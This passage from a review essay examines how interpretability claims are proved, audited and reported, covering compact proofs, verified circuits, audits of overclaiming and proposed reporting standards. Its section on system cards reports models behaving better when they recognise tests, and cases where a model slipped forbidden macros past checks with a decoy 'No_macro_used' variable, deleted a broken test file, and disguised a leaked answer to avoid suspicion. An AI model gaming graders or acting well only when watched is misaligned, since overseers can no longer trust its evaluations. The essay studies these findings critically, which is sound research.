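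An even shorter proof uses the interpretation of the attention head. Numbers far below the maximum get little attention, so the proof groups them together and assumes the worst case for what the head copies from them. If the model is correct in that case, it is correct for every number in the group.

| Proof | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
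| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Also group the small numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Same, with a cruder way of bounding sums | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The first simplification cuts the computation the proof requires by a factor of about four million and loosens the bound by less than five percentage points. The next cuts the computation by a further factor of 16 and loosens the bound by another 25 points. Every simplification uses a worst-case assumption for whatever it leaves out, so shorter proofs generally give looser bounds.

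Among proofs of the same type, the bound was tighter for models that fitted the explanation better. Gross and colleagues therefore suggest grading explanations by how tight the bound is. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) also presents compact proofs as a way to assess an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

The last two rows of the table involve the same models and about the same number of operations, yet a better way of adding up components doubles the bound. A low bound may therefore reflect a weak proof rather than a poor explanation. Checking every sequence gives the highest bound without explaining anything, so researchers have to report the length of the proof with the bound.

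Small unexplained errors are the main obstacle to extending these proofs to larger models. Suppose 100 components each add an error of +0.1 or −0.1 to a logit difference of 3. If the signs are random, the total error is typically around 1, and the model is almost always right. In the worst case the total is 10, so a proof that can't exclude the worst case can't guarantee that the model is right. Gross and colleagues had this problem even with their tiny models. When they approximated the attention head's matrices one by one, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the bound became trivial. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't accumulate.

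### Circuits with provable guarantees

Gross and colleagues prove a claim about the model's accuracy. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) proves that a circuit stays close to the model. It uses neural network verifiers, programs that determine whether any input in a region can make a network violate a stated condition.

They join the model and a copy of the circuit so that both receive the same input *z*, and have the verifier check that

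‖ circuit(*z*) − model(*z*) ‖ ≤ *δ*

for every *z* within a small distance of chosen examples. This covers infinitely many inputs, though only near those examples. A second guarantee fixes the input and varies the replacement values instead. It covers every combination of values that the excluded components could take on inputs in the region, so the circuit's faithfulness there doesn't depend on which of them a researcher happens to insert.

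The experiments used image models that are standard in verification research, not language models. Hadad and colleagues report that even infinitesimal changes to the input could break the faithfulness of circuits found by sampling. The method takes a lot of computation because each check requires running the verifier. Verifiers often compute approximate bounds for speed, so they can fail to certify a circuit that is faithful throughout the region.

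Their algorithms also guarantee different degrees of minimality. They illustrate these degrees with a network that XORs the outputs of six nodes. For inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂, node 1 outputs *x*₂, nodes 2 and 3 output *x*₁, nodes 4 and 5 output *x*₁ XOR *x*₂, and node 6 always outputs 0, so the full network outputs *x*₂.

| Guarantee | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of the nodes breaks the circuit. | Nodes 1 to 5 |
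| Locally minimal | Removing any single node breaks it. | Nodes 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of nodes breaks it. | Nodes 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit is smaller. | Node 1 |

Stronger guarantees require more checks. For *n* components, finding a quasi-minimal circuit takes on the order of log *n* checks, while finding a locally minimal one can take on the order of *n*². With 1,000 components, that is about ten checks for a quasi-minimal circuit and as many as a million for a locally minimal one.

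All four example circuits match the network exactly on every possible input, yet the last two share no nodes. Even under the strongest guarantee, a circuit can omit active nodes that cancel each other out, as the circuit containing only node 1 omits nodes 2 and 3.

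## What papers and system cards claim

Two audits have examined how often interpretability papers claim more than their evidence supports, even when the evidence itself is sound. Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of claims with the methods behind them, while Lin and Liu looked for the assumptions that causal claims need. Companies also cite interpretability evidence in system cards, which describe a new model and its safety tests.

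### 186 claims on the causal ladder

Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 papers, dated 2021 to 2026 and mostly from large machine learning and language conferences. They chose papers to cover the main types of method, did not sample at random, and have not published the list. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, read each paper, copied out its claims, and placed both the claim and its method on Pearl's ladder of association (1), intervention (2) and counterfactual (3). The score for each claim is

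gap = max(0, rung of the claim − rung of the method).

Probing is on rung 1 and patching is on rung 2. A claim's rung depends on its wording. "Is decodable from" is on rung 1, "mediates" is on rung 2, and "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" are on rung 3. A paper that uses a probe and concludes that the model "encodes" a concept has a gap of 2 between its method and its claim.

One claim had no method to score. Of the other 185, 76 (41.1%) had a gap of one rung and 23 (12.4%) had a gap of two, for a total of 53.5%. The rate was 53.3% in abstracts and 52.9% elsewhere, so lack of space in abstracts doesn't explain the gaps. Circuit-discovery papers had the highest average rate (64%) and applied papers had the lowest (35%), but there were only seven applied papers.

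The 53.5% largely reflects how the claims were worded. Opus put the methods behind 36 claims on rung 1, those behind the other 150 on rung 2, and none on rung 3. Any claim that used "encodes" or "the circuit" was therefore certain to have a gap, however good the experiments were. A claim with no gap can also be wrong. For example, causal scrubbing counts as a rung 3 method, but a false hypothesis can recover 100% of the loss under it.

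Authors may also mean less by these words than the coding rules assume. "The circuit" can mean just the circuit they found, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that "encodes" often means only "is decodable from". Their checklist for authors, in the same appendix, treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. A probing paper that says this therefore has the largest possible gap under the coding rules but none under the checklist. When Joshi and colleagues removed the 12 gaps that rested only on a definite article or a conventional verb, the rate fell to 47.0%.

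Seven language models then rated all 186 claims with the same rules and worked examples.

| Model | Claims with a gap |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 34.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.5% |
| Qwen 3 | 58.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.4% |
| Mistral Large | 65.6% |

The highest rate is nearly twice the lowest. Opus found gaps in 41.9% of claims here, compared with 53.5% in the original session, where it could search for papers and people oversaw several rounds of refinement. Joshi and colleagues call 47% to 54% the robust range, but that range accounts only for a change in the coding rules, and the choice of annotator makes a much bigger difference. Their 95% confidence interval, about 44% to 63%, accounts only for which papers were sampled.

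Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.66 for the method's rung and 0.56 for the claim's rung, against a threshold of 0.6 set in advance. All seven models agreed on whether a gap existed for only 47.8% of claims. Agreement on the size of the gap varied little by type of paper, from 0.52 for the miscellaneous group to 0.64 for papers on where models store knowledge, with circuit discovery at 0.55. These figures may overstate how reliable the ratings are, since the models all trained on text that includes interpretability papers and may share the same biases.

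People defined the rungs, reviewed the worked examples, and set up a check of 43 claims against the original papers. Of these, 84% needed no correction. Most errors concerned where in the paper a claim appeared, but in two cases Opus had overlooked an intervention. No panel of people rated the claims independently, which is a serious omission because the audit is meant to measure what a reader might wrongly conclude from the wording.

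Joshi and colleagues describe the audit as a pilot and say people should not cite it as evidence that the field's findings are untrustworthy. One of their examples supports this. A paper claimed to have "fully" reverse-engineered an algorithm, a claim one or two rungs above what its methods support, but several groups had independently replicated its findings.

### Assumptions that papers leave unstated

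Lin and Liu began with an audit of ten papers, coded by one person and chosen to cover circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. None had a section devoted to identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five used a validation metric, such as faithfulness, as evidence for causal claims without separately stating the assumptions, and three more did so in part. The other two kept metrics and assumptions separate, and both were critiques of existing methods.

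Two people then independently coded 30 papers using only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and type of method, and again found no dedicated sections. An abstract can't show whether the paper has such a section, so 0 out of 30 adds almost nothing to the earlier 0 out of 10. Lin and Liu state that they did not recode full texts, but they still present the 0 out of 30 as their robust finding.

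The coders' agreement also varied. Cohen's kappa, like alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

| What the coders judged | Same label | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Type of causal claim in the abstract | 80% | 0.56 |
| Disclosure of assumptions | 57% | 0.26 |
| Presence of a test that could falsify the claim | 77% | 0.52 |
| Use of a metric in place of assumptions | 77% | 0.43 |

On the last question, the count was 19 of 30 papers if disagreements were resolved in the paper's favour and 26 if they were resolved against it. Labels from a further round of human coding agreed poorly with the more lenient version (kappa was 0.25 for this question and 0.08 for disclosure).

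Lin and Liu argue that the coders' low agreement on disclosure strengthens their case, because it shows that papers don't state their assumptions in a stable, recognisable way. The low agreement can't show this, because the coders hadn't read the parts of the papers where authors would normally state their assumptions.

Some of what Lin and Liu say about the IOI paper is also wrong or unfair. They write that Wang and colleagues patched 10 attention heads, when the circuit has 26. They also criticize Wang and colleagues because they "never engaged with" Makelov and colleagues' concern about parallel pathways, but that critique came out a year after the IOI paper. Wang and colleagues had themselves reported a closely related problem, the backup name movers.

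Lin and Liu's coding of Wang and colleagues' paper is also doubtful. They record no falsifiability test and no sensitivity analysis for it, but Wang and colleagues used a greedy search for gaps to test whether their circuit covers every pathway, and the circuit failed. Full coverage is the first assumption Lin and Liu list for patching. One questionable entry in ten makes the exact counts unreliable, and the obvious remedy would be for a second coder to read the full papers.

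The ten papers probably do lack the sections that Lin and Liu's proposed disclosure protocol would require. But interpretability papers don't customarily include such sections, so their absence is weak evidence about whether authors thought about their assumptions. The ten papers also can't establish how common these sections are in the field. Even if the papers had been a random sample, finding none with such a section would be compatible with a true rate of up to 26%.

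### Suppressing a model's awareness of a test

Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves well only because it recognises them. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) describes 100 artificial scenarios that tempted the model to do something wrong, such as delete evidence. Sonnet 4.5 never did, but in more than 80% of cases it wrote that the scenario looked like a test.

To find out whether this awareness affected the model's behaviour, Anthropic chose 14 directions in the model's activations that might represent the awareness and steered the model away from each. Ten of the directions were sparse-autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four were differences between the activations on paired prompts, such as a prompt that introduces a fictional scenario and one that introduces a real scenario.

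All 14 interventions made the model mention testing less often. Some also led to misaligned actions, usually in 5% or fewer of the scenarios and at most in 8–9%. Suppressing ten random features of the same strength caused no misaligned actions. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, took misaligned actions in about 11% of the scenarios without steering. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour is "partially conditioned on evaluation awareness".

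The random features are a useful control because they give evidence against the idea that any strong disturbance makes the model misbehave. They match the ten chosen features in strength, but not the four directions from paired prompts, whose strengths varied. A rise from 0% to 1% is a single scenario, so the smallest effects could easily be chance.

It is harder to tell what the directions represent. Anthropic says it can't rule out that they mix awareness of testing with ethical content, but considers this less likely because neither the paired prompts nor the feature labels mention ethics. The feature for "fake or suspicious content" also makes the model more likely to output the word "fraud", and some scenarios invited the model to falsify records, so suppressing this feature might have made the model worse at noticing fraud. One transcript from a separate set of tests suggests otherwise.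 With the feature suppressed, the model used forbidden data while stating that this broke the rules.

Anthropic tuned the strength of the steering by hand to get large effects without making the output incoherent. Another strength or direction could give a different figure, so the 8–9% doesn't measure how much of the model's good behaviour depends on recognising tests. The results also varied between datasets, and in tests about financial crime, no intervention produced any misaligned actions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model's alignment is partly genuine, which is reasonable, though the model's awareness of being tested could also lie in directions that nobody suppressed.

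Anthropic also checked whether the features matter without steering. In 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model, the features' activity only weakly predicted misaligned actions among responses that didn't mention testing. Anthropic says the features explain "a small but nonzero fraction" of the variation. This claim fits the evidence and is more informative than the steering result alone.

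### Reading thoughts that a model doesn't write down

Anthropic tried to measure unstated awareness of testing in Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. It applied an "activation verbalizer", which describes activations in ordinary language, to the point just before each response in automated safety tests. After the researchers removed transcripts in which the scenario itself mentioned evaluation, 7.6% of responses showed awareness of a test, and most of these did not mention it. Another 9.4% were ambiguous. In about 2,700 responses from real coding sessions inside the company, the tool found such awareness in seven (0.3%).

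The difference between 7.6% and 0.3% is large, but the tests also differed from the coding sessions in other ways. The tests included shutdown threats and requests to buy uranium, and Anthropic acknowledges that false readings might be more common in high-stakes settings, even real ones. The descriptions are also ambiguous, since "This appears to be a simulated AI safety evaluation" could mean that the model believes it is being tested, or only that its activations reflect the input's resemblance to texts about tests.

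Anthropic compared the verbalizer with a probe for the same kind of awareness and found the two only weakly correlated. It then presented four examples that the verbalizer had flagged and whose probe activations were in the top 5%. If the two methods were unrelated, about 5% of the transcripts flagged by the verbalizer would still fall in the probe's top 5% by chance.

The company also repeated the steering experiment on an early version of Mythos Preview. When it suppressed three directions related to testing and monitoring, misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mainly cooperation with users who wanted to misuse the model. The controls were directions from unrelated sentences, such as ones about a train arriving at or leaving a station. These controls can show whether steering in general has the effect, but not whether the effect is specific to awareness of testing. One of the three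 directions came from prompts about agents that behave differently when observed, so it may also carry information about misconduct.

Another passage describes a task that the model had to complete without macros. The model used macros anyway and added an unused variable called "No_macro_used", set to "True". The verbalizer described this as a trick to mislead automated checks. Anthropic states that it did not test whether such hidden reasoning about a grader causally affected the output. But the figure caption says that the descriptions "reveal" that the model reasons about fooling a grader, which a reader could easily take as an explanation of why it added the variable.

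In a similar case, the model deleted a test file that its fix had broken. The verbalizer's descriptions for about 10% of the tokens mentioned grading, but the sparse autoencoder showed no feature for it. Anthropic trusted the verbalizer because grading came up on so many tokens, and suggested that the autoencoder was too small to have learned the feature. That may be right, but tokens from one transcript are not independent observations, so their number is weaker evidence than it seems.

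A blog post on *Would this change your answer?*, by researchers from Anthropic and its fellows programme, reports that tools that read activations did not help to predict the effects of changing a prompt. It therefore advises treating causal claims based on these tools' outputs as only "suggestive evidence". This advice applies to the grader example but not to the steering experiments, which intervened on the model.

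The post also says that claims about a model's beliefs often imply causal claims. Suppose a tool indicates that a model considered it legitimate to bypass a permission. This is reassuring only if the model wouldn't have bypassed it had it considered doing so illegitimate, and a reading of its activations doesn't show that. The post acknowledges that the behaviours in system cards are more sophisticated than those in its experiment, and that the tools might work better on them.

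They also criticize most case studies in system cards for not showing what a reader could have learned from the transcript alone. In one case from the Mythos Preview card, an earlier version of the model accidentally saw the answer to a task and submitted it with a confidence interval wide enough to avoid suspicion. The verbalizer reported an intention to avoid suspicion, but the model had already written that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight". The main new information from the tools was that no worrying features were active when the model wrote the query that exposed the answer, which Anthropic took as a sign that the exposure was an accident. That inference depends on how reliably the tools would have detected a deliberate attempt.

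## How to report relative, absolute and causal results

Authors can fix many overstated claims by rewording them, without running a new experiment. Several groups proposed rules for this in 2026, and some of the rules also require new evidence.

### The proposed standards

Lin and Liu, whose proposal is a preprint, want every paper that makes a causal claim to do five things:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal or an association, in words that readers can't take either way.
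2. Name the identification strategy, meaning the kind of evidence that is supposed to single out the cause.
3. List the identification assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, run a test that could refute it, show how the conclusion would change if it were false, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions change if key assumptions fail.

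In their abstract, they ask authors to stress-test only one assumption. Their full protocol covers every core assumption, but authors can satisfy it by describing a possible refutation without looking for one. A better rule would require a statement about every core assumption and a test of at least one.

Joshi and colleagues offer a one-page checklist. Authors record the quantity they measured, the rung of Pearl's ladder their method reaches and the rung their claim requires. If the method's rung is too low, they add interventions or weaken the claim. They also list the alternatives they haven't ruled out (the equivalence class, in plain language), what they varied to test robustness, and the models and tasks to which the result applies. The checklist is not always consistent with the paper's audit rules. For example, it classifies interchange interventions as counterfactual evidence, but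 the audit placed them one rung lower.

The most detailed proposal is Mechanistic Validity, a website last updated in May 2026 whose main pages name no author. It sorts about 27 criteria into five kinds of validity. Its reporting rules, in *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens*, start from the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of description. An implementational claim says which components are involved, an algorithmic claim names a procedure, and a computational claim names the problem that the model solves. Evidence at one level doesn't support a claim at a higher one. Authors can move up a level without noticing. For example, they may use patching to identify some heads, then call them "name movers", which already describes a procedure, and a paragraph later write that the model "computes indirect object identification", which is a computational claim.

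The same page recommends writing "a circuit faithful to" a behaviour under a named procedure, and avoiding "the circuit" unless a second method with different assumptions has found much the same components. It also recommends reporting coverage, the fraction of tested cases where the claim holds. Coverage differs from faithfulness because a circuit whose errors cancel in the average can be almost 100% faithful and still have zero coverage for the claim that it closely matches the model.

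Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Anatomy* combines these rules in a sentence template that gives the component, the behaviour, the model and task, the strength of the evidence and the level. Authors must also name the kinds of validity they haven't addressed, so that later authors can't make the claim seem stronger by quoting only half of it.

The website's own examples show that detailed criteria don't remove the need for judgement. Its case study of the IOI circuit contradicts itself about whether there is valid evidence for an algorithmic claim. It also uses 87% for both the share of the logit difference that the circuit keeps when it runs alone and the drop when researchers ablate it. These can differ greatly when the model has a backup route. Another page lists minimum reporting requirements, but its sample verdict omits two of them, a confidence interval and the full model's score.

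Other authors doubt that a fixed list is the right tool. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose questions that researchers return to as evidence accumulates. Is a head or a neuron the right unit for this behaviour? Does the model use the information found there, and for what? How do the parts depend on one another, and what stays the same in another model? A single study may address only some of these. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) want guidelines to develop from an online platform where researchers keep adding replications, failed attempts and criticism to published work.

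The requirements in these proposals fit the division into relative, absolute and causal claims fairly well, although none of the proposals sorts its rules that way. The three patterns below draw on those requirements and on the weaknesses that re-measurement and tests on known circuits have exposed.

### A relative result

Researchers who report that one explanation scores higher than another should state what they matched, which candidates they considered, how large the difference is and how uncertain it is.

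Matched comparisons use the same model, prompts, explanation size, replacement values and output measure. Without this matching, disagreements between papers are hard to interpret. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that their methods made their results impossible to compare.

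A paper should report how many candidate explanations the researchers tried, how they generated them and which ones they discarded. Suppose that all candidates are equally good and that their scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best of ten will score about 0.03 above the average, and the best of 1,000 about 0.065 above it. A method that tries 1,000 candidates will therefore beat one that tries ten by about 0.034 just because it tries more. To avoid this bias, the reported scores should come from prompts that were not used to select the explanation.

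Researchers comparing two explanations should report the uncertainty of the *difference* between them, computed on the same prompts for both. Separate confidence intervals can overlap even when one circuit beats the other on nearly every prompt. If the interval is meant to cover new templates, researchers have to resample whole templates, because thousands of sentences from 15 templates provide little evidence about a sixteenth. Joshi and colleagues did the equivalent in their audit by resampling whole papers instead of single claims.

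Even with all this in place, the result supports only the claim that A scores higher than B under these conditions. Claiming that A is the better explanation also requires evidence that the score ranks explanations correctly.

### An absolute result

A report of an absolute result needs the same description of the protocol, plus calibration, a null, a ceiling and the range of inputs. The null is the score of something known to be uninformative, such as random components or an untrained copy of the model. The ceiling is the score a correct explanation gets under the same protocol, and this may be below 100%.

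| Null | Ceiling | Where a score of 87% lies between them |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 90% of the way up |
| 85% | 100% | 13% of the way up |

The position between null and ceiling isn't yet a level of correctness, which takes calibration on several explanations of known quality.

Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* similarly argues that an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 0.48 can't be treated as evidence for a mechanism until we know what random directions, an untrained model and an unrelated task would score, and how often the result recurs with other random seeds. But *D01 — Circuit Faithfulness*, on the same website, treats recovery above 90% as proof that a circuit is "both necessary and sufficient", and recovery below 50% as a sign that significant components are missing, without calibrating either cut-off. Recovery by an isolated circuit also can't show necessity,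 because the rest of the model may contain a backup.

Some absolute results are verdicts or error rates instead of scores. Shi and colleagues test a stated null hypothesis, and Palumbo and colleagues use axioms that yield an error rate with a confidence interval. Authors who use these methods still have to justify their threshold.

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) recommends reporting results near a threshold as one-sided claims, such as "the circuit recovers at least 80%", instead of point values. It finds that the amount of data needed to certify a claim about a circuit grows with the inverse square of the distance between the true value and the threshold, so a weaker claim is often the better choice. If the true value is 87%, showing that it exceeds 85% takes about 12 times as much data as showing that it exceeds 80%, since (7/2)² is 12.25.

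The range of inputs includes how the researchers produced them and how the explanation does on the worst ones.

### A causal result

A causal report describes the intervention, the identification assumptions, the rival mechanisms and what each mechanism predicts. Hu and colleagues recount an experiment on mice that shows why these predictions matter. While a mouse waits to move, neural activity on both sides of its motor cortex predicts the movement. Each side might sustain this activity by itself, the two sides might be redundant copies, or each might depend on the other.

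In 2016, Li and colleagues briefly silenced one side. Its activity was disturbed but quickly recovered, so the plan didn't depend on uninterrupted activity there. When they silenced both sides, the activity didn't recover before the waiting period ended. Together, the results suggest that either side can hold the plan and use it to restore the other. Silencing only one side would not have explained where the recovery came from.

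For a circuit, a short table can list the mechanisms not yet ruled out as rows and the interventions as columns, with each mechanism's predicted results in the cells. Mechanisms with the same predictions in every column remain in the equivalence class, and the conclusion has to hold for all of them.

Interpreting a null result also requires assumptions. Lin and Liu point out that when ablating a neuron changes nothing, the concept may be spread over many neurons.

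### Rewriting "the circuit explains 87% of the behaviour"

The sentence is common shorthand for Wang and colleagues' result on the 26-head circuit in GPT-2 Small. "Explains" could refer to any of the three claims.

As a relative claim, it would read: "On the same prompts, with all heads outside each circuit set to the same averages, this circuit comes *D* closer to the model's average logit difference than circuit B, which also has 26 heads (95% interval *L* to *U*)." This claim still needs a circuit B, an account of how the researchers found it, and values for *D* and the interval. In the original paper's comparison, the naive 13-head circuit came closer to the model's average than this circuit did.

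The absolute version would read, "On IOI sentences from 15 templates, the circuit recovers 87% of the average logit difference (95% interval *L* to *U*). Random sets of 26 heads recover *N*%, and circuits known to be correct recover *C*%. Where the correct circuit is known, circuits that score about 87% contain *X*% of its heads."

Only the 87% and the description of the sentences are available. *Mechanistic Validity* notes that without an interval the figure could be uncertain by two percentage points or by 15, and that nothing shows whether 87% is good. Researchers could estimate *C* and *X* on models with built-in circuits, such as those in *InterpBench*, but they would still have to show that the estimates apply to GPT-2 Small. Until then, authors should give only the first sentence, with its interval, because it reports a measurement without grading the explanation.

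The causal version might be "GPT-2 Small chooses the right name by means of this circuit, under the following assumptions." Lin and Liu work through this example and list the first three assumptions in the table. The fourth is needed if "this circuit" includes the labels on the heads.

| Assumption | Evidence so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit covers every pathway | A greedy search found removals after which circuit and model differed by up to 3.09 | A revised circuit that passes the same search |
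| The intervention doesn't activate other pathways | Backup heads take over when the name movers are gone | The same knockouts with backup heads pinned at their normal values |
| The logit difference captures the behaviour | The model prefers the right name to the repeated one in 99.3% of sentences, but a separate study puts its accuracy at 79.7% | A comparison of whole outputs with the original replacement values |
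| The heads do what their labels say | Name movers copy names, but the authors skipped some checks on other heads | Tests that would fail if the labels were wrong |

The first assumption failed its test, so Lin and Liu's last requirement applies and the conclusion has to change. Researchers can still write, "With all other heads held at their averages, these 26 heads and the model's MLPs are enough to keep 87% of the average logit difference on these sentences." This is still a causal claim, because it reports the effect of an intervention. To restore the phrase "by means of this circuit", researchers would also have to rule out rivals, including the naive circuit and the better-scoring circuits that automated searches have found.

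### Objections to disclosure rules

Rules like these could discourage exploratory work, which often starts from a suggestive pattern with no controls. Joshi and colleagues reply that their checklist isn't meant to raise barriers to publication, and that a narrow claim with a clear scope contributes more than a broad one worded more strongly than its evidence supports. Lan and colleagues would restrict guidelines to minimal requirements and remove any that prove arbitrary. Mechanistic Validity has a "Proposed" category for hypotheses not yet tested by intervention.

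These replies work well for rules about wording, because a weaker sentence takes no extra effort to write. They work less well for calibration or a second discovery method, which can take longer than the original study. Also, if reviewers prefer bold claims, authors who list everything they haven't tested will lose out to authors who don't. The sensible compromise is to require more of stronger claims. A system card that relies on a circuit to argue that a model is safe should have to include calibration, but a paper that presents a candidate circuit for others to test should not.

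It may also be too early for formal standards. Lin and Liu respond that they don't impose a particular causal framework and only ask authors to state what their interventions already assume. Lan and colleagues accept more of the objection, saying that nobody should adopt or trust an auditing system until people have tested and refined it in practice.

A more serious worry is that disclosure becomes a formality. Lin and Liu want reviewers to distinguish real assumptions and tests from perfunctory ones, and they supply concrete templates for each method. But authors can copy those templates into a methods section as boilerplate. They could list "patching activates no parallel pathway" as an assumption, add that a parallel pathway would count against this assumption, and never look for one. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and would treat guidelines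 as one consideration among many. Requiring at least one test with a reported result would help more than better templates, because reviewers can check a result.

Lin and Liu model their approach on econometrics, where authors who claim a causal effect are expected to state the assumptions behind it. They concede that this custom didn't end disputes about identification, and say they are borrowing only the habit of disclosure. That restriction is wise, because the specific assumptions transfer poorly. For example, economists often assume that treating one person doesn't affect another person's outcome. The equivalent assumption holds automatically for prompts, since each run is separate, but it is false by design for attention heads, since later heads respond to earlier ones.

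Economists usually can't rerun a recession with one policy changed, so they have to argue from stated assumptions. Interpretability researchers can run the experiment, so there is a stronger case for demanding tests from them and less reason to copy economists' practice of disclosing assumptions. Lin and Liu offer no evidence that disclosure made economists' conclusions more accurate.

Lan and colleagues cite other precedents, such as MIAME, a list of the minimum information that biologists should report about microarray experiments, and GRADE, a system for rating the certainty of medical evidence. MIAME may be the closer model for faithfulness scores, because the main problem with them is often that papers don't describe the protocol.

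Finally, authors might evade the rules by wording their claims descriptively. Lin and Liu acknowledge this limit of their protocol, which applies only to papers that use causal vocabulary. The rules still work if readers take away only the description, because the claim is weaker. They fail when a paper uses "is associated with" in the abstract and then recommends ablating the component to make a model safer. That recommendation depends on the causal claim that ablation will have this effect, which the paper never states.

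The coding rules in Joshi and colleagues' audit close part of this gap. A hedge doesn't lower a claim's rung, so "may encode" counts the same as "encodes", and a story about how "the model uses X to do Y" counts as a claim about mechanism even if the paper doesn't present it as one. But these rules also penalise honest hedging. Asking what must be true for the paper's conclusion or recommendation to hold is a better test than searching for particular verbs. Joshi and colleagues' examples of careful wording also support this approach. They praise a paper on probes in deployed systems for reporting that the probes "fail to generalise", which describes a tool's performance without implying anything about what the model computes.

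### Adoption so far

None of the proposals lists a conference, benchmark or laboratory that has adopted it. Lin and Liu recommend that NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, three large machine learning conferences, add their protocol to existing submission checklists. Lan and colleagues published their article at ACL 2026, a leading computational linguistics conference, but acknowledge that their platform depends on users it doesn't yet have.

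In 2024, *InterpBench* said that an agreed protocol for checking a proposed circuit would give results much stronger support. Two years later, Lan and colleagues wrote that the field still had no widely accepted and consistently enforced approach. Hu and colleagues likewise find that the field lacks a general logic for inferring claims about mechanisms from results.

Some existing practices independently overlap with the proposals. *MIB* gives every method the same prompts and replacement values, which enforces much of the matching that a relative result needs. In the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card, Anthropic compared its steering with steering on random features at equal strength, as a null comparison. Neither the benchmark nor the system card requires authors to state identification assumptions or rival mechanisms.
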